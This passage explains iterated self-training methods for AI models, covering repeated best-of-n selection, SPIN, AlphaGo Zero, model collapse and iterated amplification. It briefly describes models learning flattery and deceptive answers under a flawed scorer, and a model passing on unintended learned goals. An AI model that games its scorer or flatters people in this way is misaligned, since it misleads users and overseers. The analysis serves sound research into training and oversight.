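After $k$ rounds the probability is $u^{n^k}$, which is the formula for choosing the best of $n^k$ samples from the original policy. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, use this equivalence to train models towards a large best-of-$n$ in small steps. Putting $n^k$ into the earlier KL formula gives the distance from the start:

$$k\ln n - \frac{n^k-1}{n^k}.$$

With four samples per round, the results are:

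| Rounds | Equivalent to the best of | KL from the previous policy (nats) | KL from the original policy (nats) | Chance of a top-scoring output that began at one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.0004% |
| 3 | 64 | 0.64 | 3.2 | 0.006% |
| 5 | 1,024 | 0.64 | 5.9 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 0.64 | 12.9 | 65% |

Ten rounds can make an output about a million times as likely. A developer who compared each model only with its predecessor would see the same small change every time. The ten changes would add up to 6.4 nats, half the true distance between the original and final models. The sum is too low because each round's change is measured on that round's outputs. Nearly all of the final model's outputs come from the very top of the original range, where each round made outputs about four times as likely, a change of $\ln 4 = 1.39$ nats per round.

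Ten rounds of the loop also take only 40 samples per prompt, while direct selection would need more than a million to achieve the same effect.

These figures assume that no two outputs tie, that the same scorer judges every round, and that training copies the selected outputs exactly. If outputs do tie, the equivalence with best-of-$n^k$ still holds, but the KL formula gives only an upper bound, as it does for a single round.

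Exact copying is the least realistic assumption. If a developer draws four answers to each of 10,000 prompts, an answer type with a one-in-a-million chance per draw has a 96% chance of not appearing. The model then has no example of it to copy, so that type may stay rare or disappear. Generalisation can also make an output grow faster than the formula's limit of $n$ per round. If the selected answers are slightly more flattering than the rest, for instance, the model might learn to flatter more than any of them did.

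If the verifier only separates right from wrong, a model that perfectly copied the correct solutions to its training problems would get all those problems right, and the loop would end after one round with nothing left to select. The later gains of STaR and ReST-EM must therefore come from imperfect copying and from problems that the model became able to solve along the way. Both methods restart from the original network each round, but progress carries over because the training data come from the latest model. Restarting also seems to limit side effects, as Singh and colleagues found that a model trained this way did much better on a second programming test than one trained continuously.

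In experiments with news summaries, Sessa and colleagues repeated selection with two or four samples per round. The reward kept rising, whereas it levelled off in single-round training with 4, 8 or 16 samples. The model also kept moving away from its starting point, gaining about as much reward per nat of divergence as in the single-round runs. Google fine-tuned its Gemma 1.1 models, released in 2024, with a version of this method that uses two samples at a time.

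A flawed scorer can therefore do harm within a few rounds. In the earlier example, where the scorer overrated deceptive answers, the original model's answers had an average true worth of 0.55 points. With four samples per round, that average would rise to 0.94 after three rounds, then fall to 0.77 after four and 0.36 after five.

Distillation can also bring a model back towards its starting point. In *Extreme Region Policy Distillation* (2026), a student model trained on a teacher's behaviour averaged 71.1 on maths tests, compared with the teacher's 73.8, and its KL divergence from the base model was a quarter of the teacher's.

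### Where different loops end

Best-of-$n$ training heads for whatever the scorer rates highest. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, designed a loop that heads for a fixed set of example answers instead. Their method, SPIN, has the current model answer each prompt in the set. A new model then trains to prefer the example answer $y$ to the old model's answer $y'$, by minimising

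$$\mathbb{E}\left[\ln\left(1+e^{-(f(x,y)-f(x,y'))}\right)\right],$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $f$ measures how strongly the new model favours an answer.

Once the model's answers look just like the examples, the new model has no difference left to learn. Chen and colleagues prove that training reaches its optimum only when the distribution of the model's answers matches that of the examples. If people wrote the examples, a perfectly trained SPIN model copies those people exactly, and the performance ceiling applies. SPIN still raised one model's average on a set of benchmarks from 58.14 to 63.16, while further ordinary fine-tuning on the same kind of data failed to improve scores or even lowered them. This is probably because ordinary fine-tuning had copied the examples imperfectly and SPIN closed part of the gap.

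*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes AlphaGo Zero, which learns Go without imitating human games. Its training method is a version of expert iteration, developed independently of Anthony and colleagues. A network that starts with random settings plays against itself, using 1,600 playouts of tree search per move. It then learns to predict the search's moves and the winner of each game, and the improved network guides the search in the next games.

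After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100–0. A larger network trained for 40 days did better still:

| Program | Learned from human games | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, version that beat Fan Hui | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo, version that beat Lee Sedol | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes | 4,858 |
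| AlphaGo Zero | No | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | No | 3,055 |

On this scale, a player rated 200 points above an opponent wins about 75% of games. Search added more than 2,000 points to the network's rating, so even after 40 days of training the network had a much stronger player to learn from. AlphaGo Master beat top professionals 60–0 online, so human games don't seem to have limited it to human level. But it lost to AlphaGo Zero by 89 games to 11.

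To compare learning from people with learning from self-play, Silver and colleagues trained another network of the same design as AlphaGo Zero to predict expert human moves. It predicted them better than the self-taught AlphaGo Zero and played better at first, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered several corner sequences that professionals use, then came to prefer variations that were previously unknown. It didn't learn about ladders, a capturing pattern that beginners learn early, until late in training. DeepMind (2017) called it "arguably the strongest Go player in history".

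*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) introduced AlphaZero, which applies the method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Chess programs were already superhuman, but their developers had tuned them to that one game and couldn't adapt them to another without a lot of work.

STaR and ReST-EM need people to supply problems with answers or tests. *Absolute Zero* (2025) has a language model set its own programming tasks instead. The model writes a short program and an input, and a computer runs the program to find the output. The computer rejects programs that have errors, are unsafe or give different outputs on different runs. The model then practises predicting a program's output, working out an input that produces a given output, or writing a program that fits a set of examples.

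Running the program gives a reliable answer, but it doesn't show whether the task was worth setting. A model could keep improving at puzzles that have little to do with the software people need. Human text also still influences the loop, because the model that proposes the tasks was first pretrained on that text.

### Training on outputs that nobody selected

If a model trains on an unselected sample of its own outputs, each output stays equally common on average, but chance makes it more or less common in each round. A phrase with a probability of one in a thousand has a 37% chance of being absent from 1,000 samples. If it is absent, a model that copies those samples exactly will never produce it again. Over many rounds, rare outputs disappear and errors build up, a process researchers call model collapse.

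*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that collapse no longer occurs if developers add generated data to the real data instead of replacing it. A simple case shows why. Suppose a model learns the average length of a web page from a batch of real pages, then writes an equally large batch for the next model to learn from. Each batch adds a new random error of about the same size. If each batch replaces the last, the variance of the hundredth model's error is 100 times that of the first. If the developer keeps every batch, the batch added in round $t$ makes up only $1/t$ of the data, so its error adds only $1/t^2$ as much variance. The total then never exceeds

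$$1 + \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{9} + \dots = \tfrac{\pi^2}{6} \approx 1.64$$

times the first model's variance.

Selecting the outputs can stop quality from falling, but it may reduce variety even faster. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) repeatedly retrained an image generator on pictures chosen to match a fixed set of preferences. The generator produced more and more aeroplanes, the most preferred of its ten image categories. When an attacker corrupted the choices, adding a limited amount of real data didn't prevent the damage. Language models can lose variety in a similar way. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) studies a model trained to answer as it would if it had seen a correct solution. This training preserves the relative odds of two correct answers only if the solutions shown support both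 equally.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) analyses training loops in which the model's outputs also change what users like. If the model trains only on outputs that users chose, whichever output has an early advantage eventually takes over. With enough reference data from outside the loop, the system settles at the same outcome wherever it starts.

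Reference data can also limit how far best-of-$n$ training moves a model. Suppose a share $\alpha$ of each round's data comes from the original policy and the rest from best-of-$n$ on the latest model. If no output is more than $r$ times as likely as at the start, the next round's limit is

$$\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,n\,r.$$

With $n=4$ and 80% original data, this limit never rises above four, however many rounds follow. With 50% original data, it roughly doubles each round. The limit stops growing only if more than 75% of the data is original, so a developer who wants that has to give up most of the effect of selection.

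### Iterated amplification

All the loops that aim above human level so far need a score, the rules of a game or a program that checks answers. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed iterated amplification, a loop for tasks that are too complicated for a person to judge directly. It resembles expert iteration, but a person who divides up the problem replaces the search and the external reward.

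*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes the procedure using an operation, $\mathrm{Amp}(M)$, in which a person answers a question with help from a model $M$. A new model learns to imitate the person's assisted answers, then becomes the assistant in the next round.

Suppose someone has to check whether a 500-page budget is consistent. The first model can answer only questions that a person could answer in a few minutes. The person splits the budget into ten parts, asks the model about each and combines the results. The next model learns to do all this in one step, so the person can ask it ten larger questions. After three rounds, one answer from the model can replace up to 1,111 small human judgements ($1 + 10 + 100 + 1{,}000$).

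The method aims to match what a large group could achieve while keeping every step one that a person would take. Christiano and colleagues report that it learned complex behaviour efficiently in algorithmic tasks. These tasks have definite answers, so the result is only limited evidence that the method would work for questions that depend on human judgement.

One objection is that some problems may not divide into small parts. A mathematician who sees how to prove a theorem may rely on years of familiarity with the whole subject, and perhaps no set of ten-minute questions could replace that. The loop would then stop improving the model once it reached problems that people don't know how to split.

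Errors can also accumulate. If each of the 1,111 judgements has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, all of them will be correct in only about one of every 70,000 attempts. The person can ask the same question in several ways and compare the answers, but this won't catch a mistake that the model makes every time.

Keeping human judgement in each step doesn't guarantee good judgement overall, either. Someone might list the employees who took sick leave in March without knowing that a manager will use the list to decide whom to dismiss. They might refuse if they saw the whole plan. The two nurses whose separate treatments became dangerous when combined had the same problem, but this method divides up the information on purpose.

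The model may also learn something other than what the person intended, and pass it on when it becomes the next assistant. The 2020 overview discusses a version in which the person, helped by the current model, inspects the model being trained whenever its target changes, but this works only if the person can recognise the problem. The overview also notes that $\mathrm{Amp}(M)$ needn't always involve a person. Leaving the person out would make training cheaper, but the judgement in those steps would then come from a model's imitation of a person.
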